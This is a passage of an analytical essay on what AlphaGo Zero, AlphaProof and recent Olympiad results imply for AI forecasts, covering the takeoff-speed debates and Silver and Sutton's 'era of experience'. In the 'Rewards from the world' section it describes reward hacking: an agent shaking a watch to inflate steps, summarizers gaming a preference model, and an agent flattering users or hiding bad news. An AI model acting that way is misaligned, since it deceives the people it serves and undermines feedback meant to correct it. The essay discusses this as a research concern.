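Suitable research questions are scarce because each needs a good unpublished paper whose authors are willing to grade the attempt. Chemistry has an enormous supply of untested reactions, and testing them is limited mainly by materials and machine time. In robotics, randomised simulators and generated worlds are starting to make practice environments easier to produce.

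The agents in research and chemistry draw on most of what people have written about their fields, and GPT-5 designed its first plates from that knowledge alone. Physical control is the closest of the three to AlphaZero, because the hand, the drone and the walking robot all learned without copying people. Their designers still had to define the reward, which for the walking robot meant defining standing upright and moving forwards in numbers.

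## What forecasters infer from the narrow systems

Forecasters who draw conclusions about general AI from narrow systems disagree mainly about how much it matters that people built the systems' training environments and defined their rewards.

### The 2017 exchange over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could gain ability fast enough to overtake the rest of the world, a scenario Yudkowsky calls "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, because a better architecture (the basic design of a learning system) might bring sudden gains in many fields, as a change in brain design did when humans diverged from chimpanzees. Hanson expected many companies to make gradual progress, accumulating knowledge of particular fields and selling one another specialised components.

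In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. On Hanson's account, centuries of human knowledge about Go should have been hard to replace, but AlphaGo Zero played better without it. Its design was also simpler than its predecessors', and DeepMind had not needed a market of suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being far out of reach, without any program redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had expected self-improvement to drive rapid gains, so this was faster than even he had predicted, and he admits that he lost money betting against AlphaGo.

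Yudkowsky concedes that AlphaGo Zero is not general and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. But people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. He argues that anyone who still expects slow progress must now assume that the wider world is full of facts that are hard to learn however fast a machine thinks, and that AI cannot quickly absorb the ones humanity has collected over centuries. He suggests writing this assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

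AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games over three days of training, and a human player learns far more from each game. The program made up the difference by playing against itself very quickly, but a system that learns from lab experiments could not practice that quickly if each one took a day in an incubator.

Hanson replied that programmers have long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a formula to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another of these. Such tools had never added up to general AI. In his experience, software that does broad work combines many tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than the design of any one tool. Finding one more good tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a few of them will ever be enough. After an earlier exchange about Go, he had written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that big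 innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones. He estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all fields.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wrote about the program that week. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests that researchers could build candidate safety methods directly into AlphaGo Zero's architecture and test them. He set out his views on takeoff speeds later, in 2018, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the heir to Hanson's gradualism.

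### Was AlphaGo a jump?

Christiano expects that before any very powerful AI, there will be a slightly worse one. Since companies will be trying hard to make AI useful, he thinks the slightly worse version will already have large effects. He turned this into a forecast that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Yudkowsky objects that small differences in design can have large effects. He compares this to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, only about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If the factor is 1.001, the number of neutrons instead grows about 22,000-fold. An AI that can almost improve itself might likewise be a poor guide to one that can. He expects fairly ordinary economic growth until some system crosses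 such a threshold.

In 2021 the two of them argued over whether Go had followed a trend. According to Christiano, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before DeepMind's work. The best program of 2017 was about 3,200 points above those of 2012, which would have taken 16 years at that rate, so it arrived 11 years ahead of the trend. Some of that lead came from faster hardware, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate differences. He first reduced his estimate of the lead to between seven and nine years, then settled on about ten.

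Christiano accepts that Go saw a large jump, and attributes it to neglect: so few people had worked seriously on Go that one well-funded team could make many years of progress at once. He expects such gaps to be rare in economically important technologies, because competitors close them. Yudkowsky suspected that the smooth trend in Christiano's graph was a product of hindsight, since a historian can look for a measure that makes past progress seem regular, but the graph dated from 2014.

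How surprising AlphaGo's success was also depends on when the forecast was made. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom guessed that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the usual rate, but it took two years. Just before the match against Lee Sae Dol, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, forecasters on the public site Good Judgment Open gave it a 65% chance of winning.

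### What has happened since

Developers outside DeepMind built KataGo and Leela Chess Zero from its published descriptions of the method, and in 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same score on the International Mathematical Olympiad at about the same time. Both facts support Hanson's and Christiano's view that a leading laboratory is unlikely to stay far ahead.

Yudkowsky's view of architecture has held up better than Hanson's. A single language model now writes proofs, code and essays, and its design is simple compared with the software Hanson had in mind. The model's billions of weights come from training rather than from a market of component suppliers, which weakens Hanson's possible reply that the complexity has moved into the weights and the tools around the model. Yudkowsky has since written that he was surprised by how little design complexity is needed to produce systems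 that generalise.

General systems absorb human knowledge during pretraining instead of discarding it, contrary to what AlphaGo Zero suggested. This weakens the assumption that Yudkowsky told his readers to watch, at least for knowledge that people have written down. The assumption still looks reasonable for knowledge that only experiments can supply. GPT-5 had learned about protein synthesis from text, but it still needed the robots' measurements to determine which recipes worked.

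The most precise prediction was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 under the contest's time limits, and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%. Christiano said a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, while a silver would change neither.

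AlphaProof won silver in 2024 and solved Problem 6, but this did not count as solving the hardest problem. Under Christiano's definition, the hardest was Problem 3 whenever Problem 3 was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra, as in 2024, and AlphaProof failed on Problem 3. A year later two language models won gold, which Christiano had thought unlikely, but neither solved Problem 6, the hardest problem that year by his definition.

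Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it supports his view over Christiano's by odds of two to one. That is modest evidence, and Christiano warned that neither of them had thought about the question for long. He also said the outcome would be little evidence about whether progress is smooth, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate. General language models that had learned from human text settled the bet, rather than a descendant of AlphaZero.

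### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton make the most direct case for reading the narrow systems as precedents. According to Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025), their essay appeared in April 2025 as a chapter of a forthcoming book, *Designing an Intelligence*. They argue that AI developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. A fixed stock of artificial data would not help for long either, because an improving learner soon outgrows it. They conclude that the data has to come from the learner's own attempts, which become more demanding as it improves.

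Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero as a program that discovered its own knowledge, and AlphaProof as one that did so in a field where human demonstrations already existed. They say that AlphaProof was exposed to around 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. These figures leave out the network's pretraining on human text and its continued imitation of human proofs during RL.

Silver and Sutton also appeal to the history of science. An agent trained to imitate human thinking 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton expect an AI that doesn't run such tests to become an echo chamber. This is a good argument against imitation alone, but it gives little support for starting from nothing, since the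 physicists who overturned Newton's mechanics had studied it first.

Three months after the essay said that AlphaProof had eclipsed approaches centred on human data, language models writing ordinary prose beat AlphaProof's score in far less time. The essay's supporters can reply that those models also learned by RL. But their broad human knowledge, which was supposed to limit them, had helped them outperform the specialised prover.

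The essay also predicts agents that learn in one continuous stream for months or years. AlphaEvolve's Gemini models, the agents in the research test and GPT-6 Astra in its games all ran with fixed weights. Silver and Sutton's definition of learning from experience includes models that adapt by keeping their attempts in working memory, so Astra's success at unfamiliar games counts in their favor. But those games are short compared with the months or years the essay predicts.

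### Rewards from the world

Silver and Sutton's proposal to use measured rewards raises the problem of choosing what to measure. They suggest that a neural network could do this, taking in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputting the reward. If a user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would be adjusted over time based on the user's satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could steer a large amount of learning.

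An agent rewarded for the step count on a user's watch could learn to recommend a brisk walk, but it could also learn that shaking the watch raises the count. Silver and Sutton expect feedback to correct such errors. In their example, the reward for a system told to maximise paperclips would change when people showed concern, long before the system used up the Earth's resources. They admit this does not guarantee that the agent's goals match the user's.

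Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2025 that this leaves the central problem unsolved. He agrees that powerful future AI will probably consist of RL agents, but he thinks nobody knows how to design a reward that makes them care about what people want. An agent rewarded for the user's satisfaction can raise that satisfaction by, for example, flattering the user or hiding bad news. The user would notice a weak agent's clumsy attempts, but feedback becomes a less dependable way to correct the agent as it gets better at predicting the user.

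The objection is mainly about safety, but it also affects forecasts of ability. An agent that earns its reward by shaking the watch does not become a better fitness coach, however much experience it collects. This could not happen in chess, because winning is the whole task. It has already happened with summarizers trained to score well on a model of human preferences, whose summaries scored higher and higher while people liked them less.

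Measured rewards also arrive only as fast as real-world events allow, which Silver and Sutton mention as a possible safeguard. Even if an AI designs a drug, the trials take time, and this may slow self-improvement. The same delay would slow the arrival of superhuman ability in fields that depend on such measurements.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported his departure at the end of January. According to Fortune (2026), British company records show that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025 and Silver became a director in January.

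In April, Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, in Europe's largest seed round. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), from Cooley, a law firm that worked on the round, gives the company's mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence" through a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience. The investors include Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026).

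"All knowledge" goes further than the essay's hope of combining AlphaZero's power of discovery with the breadth that human data gave language models. Lightspeed, one of the two lead investors, writes in *Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will learn by interacting with engineering environments instead of extrapolating from human-produced data. If the company does start without human data, it will run a cleaner test than R1-Zero or Absolute Zero, which both began from pretrained models.

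In September, Fortune reported that the company had confirmed several senior hires and declined to comment further. So far, the company has disclosed little beyond its mission, the large sum it has raised and a list of staff. The investment shows that experienced investors trust Silver's record, which is in games and formal mathematics.

### Progress follows the check

Wei's verifier's law suggests a different forecast from the same systems. Under this law, AlphaZero was an early example of AI surpassing people at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and exactly, and AI will surpass people in some fields long before others. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued similarly in 2025 that traditional programming automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. To judge whether a task is verifiable, he asks whether an attempt can start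 afresh, whether many attempts are practical, and whether an automatic process can score them.

The thesis fits the difference between coding agents, which improve quickly against tests, and research agents, which do competent engineering and then draw bad conclusions. It does not fit every case, because a checker can reward a success only after a model achieves one. Lean can exactly check a proof of any of the 68 Erdős statements in Epoch AI's test, yet the best model solved only two in its first runs.

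After an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the company's researchers said that contest proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, and that progress had required going beyond rewards with clear-cut checks. They did not publish the method, so outsiders cannot tell what replaced those checks.

Defenders of the thesis can fairly answer that experts marking a contest proof nearly always agree, which puts it closer to chess than to a business plan. But the thesis can't forecast anything if "verifiable" means whatever some trained grader can score. It needs measurements taken beforehand, such as how long a check takes and how often independent experts agree. The NeurIPS committees disagreed on a quarter of their decisions, which suggests that judging research would do badly on such a scale.

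People can also make tasks easier to verify. Programmers write tests, mathematicians extend Lean's library, and Molecule.one built a laboratory for AI models. A forecaster who accepts the thesis therefore has to predict where people will pay for verification, which depends on economics as much as on the nature of the task.

### Pretraining plus reinforcement learning

Others conclude that developers already have the necessary ingredients. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge and occasional successes at hard tasks, and RL makes those successes reliable enough to build on. This view gained support from the 2025 Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) notes that the programs that beat people at Go and poker had trained only for those games, while the Olympiad models were general ones also trained for language, coding and science. The software developer Simon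 Willison found Google's gold much more impressive than the previous year's silver because a single model earned it within the time limit, without anyone translating the problems by hand.

OpenAI's researchers described progress in terms of how long the problems that models can solve take the best people. That time had risen about tenfold at each step, from about six seconds to one minute, then ten, then about a hundred at the Olympiad. Another tenfold increase would bring it to about two working days, and one more to about a month. However, all the problems so far are mathematics problems that somebody had already solved, and a month of research also includes deciding what to work on.

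Epoch AI doubts that the gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad revealed much new ability. In May 2025, two months before the contest, Google announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think model had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US Olympiad. The gold therefore looks more like the continuation of a trend than a jump, which is consistent with the view that existing methods will keep working.

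A stronger doubt is that nobody has shown a language model can keep improving its own weights indefinitely, across many fields, without new data from outside. AlphaZero's weights kept improving the longer it played, and a group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pen and paper would also come out knowing more. Self-play on planted bugs and Absolute Zero's invented puzzles are attempts at this with language models, but their runs have been short.

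### Testing the inference

All these forecasts start from a list of successes that is not a fair sample. DeepMind chose Go because it suited the method, and Fawzi and colleagues turned matrix multiplication into a game so that the method would apply. If only ten of 100 kinds of work had an exact simulator and an instant check, a laboratory could attempt eight of those ten and succeed every time, but its perfect record would not show how it would do on the other 90.

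The best reply to the objection that laboratories succeed because they choose their own problems is that outsiders chose some of the later tests. Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the Olympiad years before an AI won it, Thomas Bloom picked Epoch AI's Erdős problems for their difficulty, and ARC Prize designed games that are easy for people but had been hard for machines. But outsiders can only set tests that somebody can score, so the whole sample is still weighted towards work that can be checked.

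Laboratories also publish few of their failures. Silver and Sutton list 11 tasks that RL had mastered: backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Stratego, Atari games, StarCraft II, Dota 2, Gran Turismo, a Rubik's cube in a robot's hand, and the cooling of data centres. Nine are games. The success rate would be about three in four if researchers had seriously tried 15 tasks and one in ten if they had tried 110, but nobody knows how many they tried. Google mentions only in passing the RL system that AlphaEvolve's short formula outperformed, and OpenAI has not listed the problems that its model failed to solve.

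One reply is that a single success proves that something is possible, however many failures preceded it, and that a failure may only mean the method came too early. AlphaProof failed at combinatorics in 2024, and within two years AlphaProof Nexus solved open problems in that field. This reply works for claims about what AI can eventually do. Failures missing from the record matter much more to a forecaster who wants to know how soon AI will succeed, or in what share of fields.

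The last objection is that skill did not carry over from one task to another. Each AlphaZero network played only one game. The method transferred to new problems because people adapted it, for example by inventing TensorGame and AssemblyGame. A program that needs its designers to create a new game for every task is weak evidence about a program that would handle unfamiliar tasks on its own.

Yudkowsky would answer that the generality of the method is the remarkable part, since evolution did not give people a separate organ for chemistry or Go either. Language models are a better answer, because one network learns many skills and some of them transfer to other tasks. Wei and colleagues' coding model practised only on code and tests, yet it improved on problems described in ordinary English. But transfer has limits, since reinforcement learning on checked answers did little to improve R1-Zero's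 writing.
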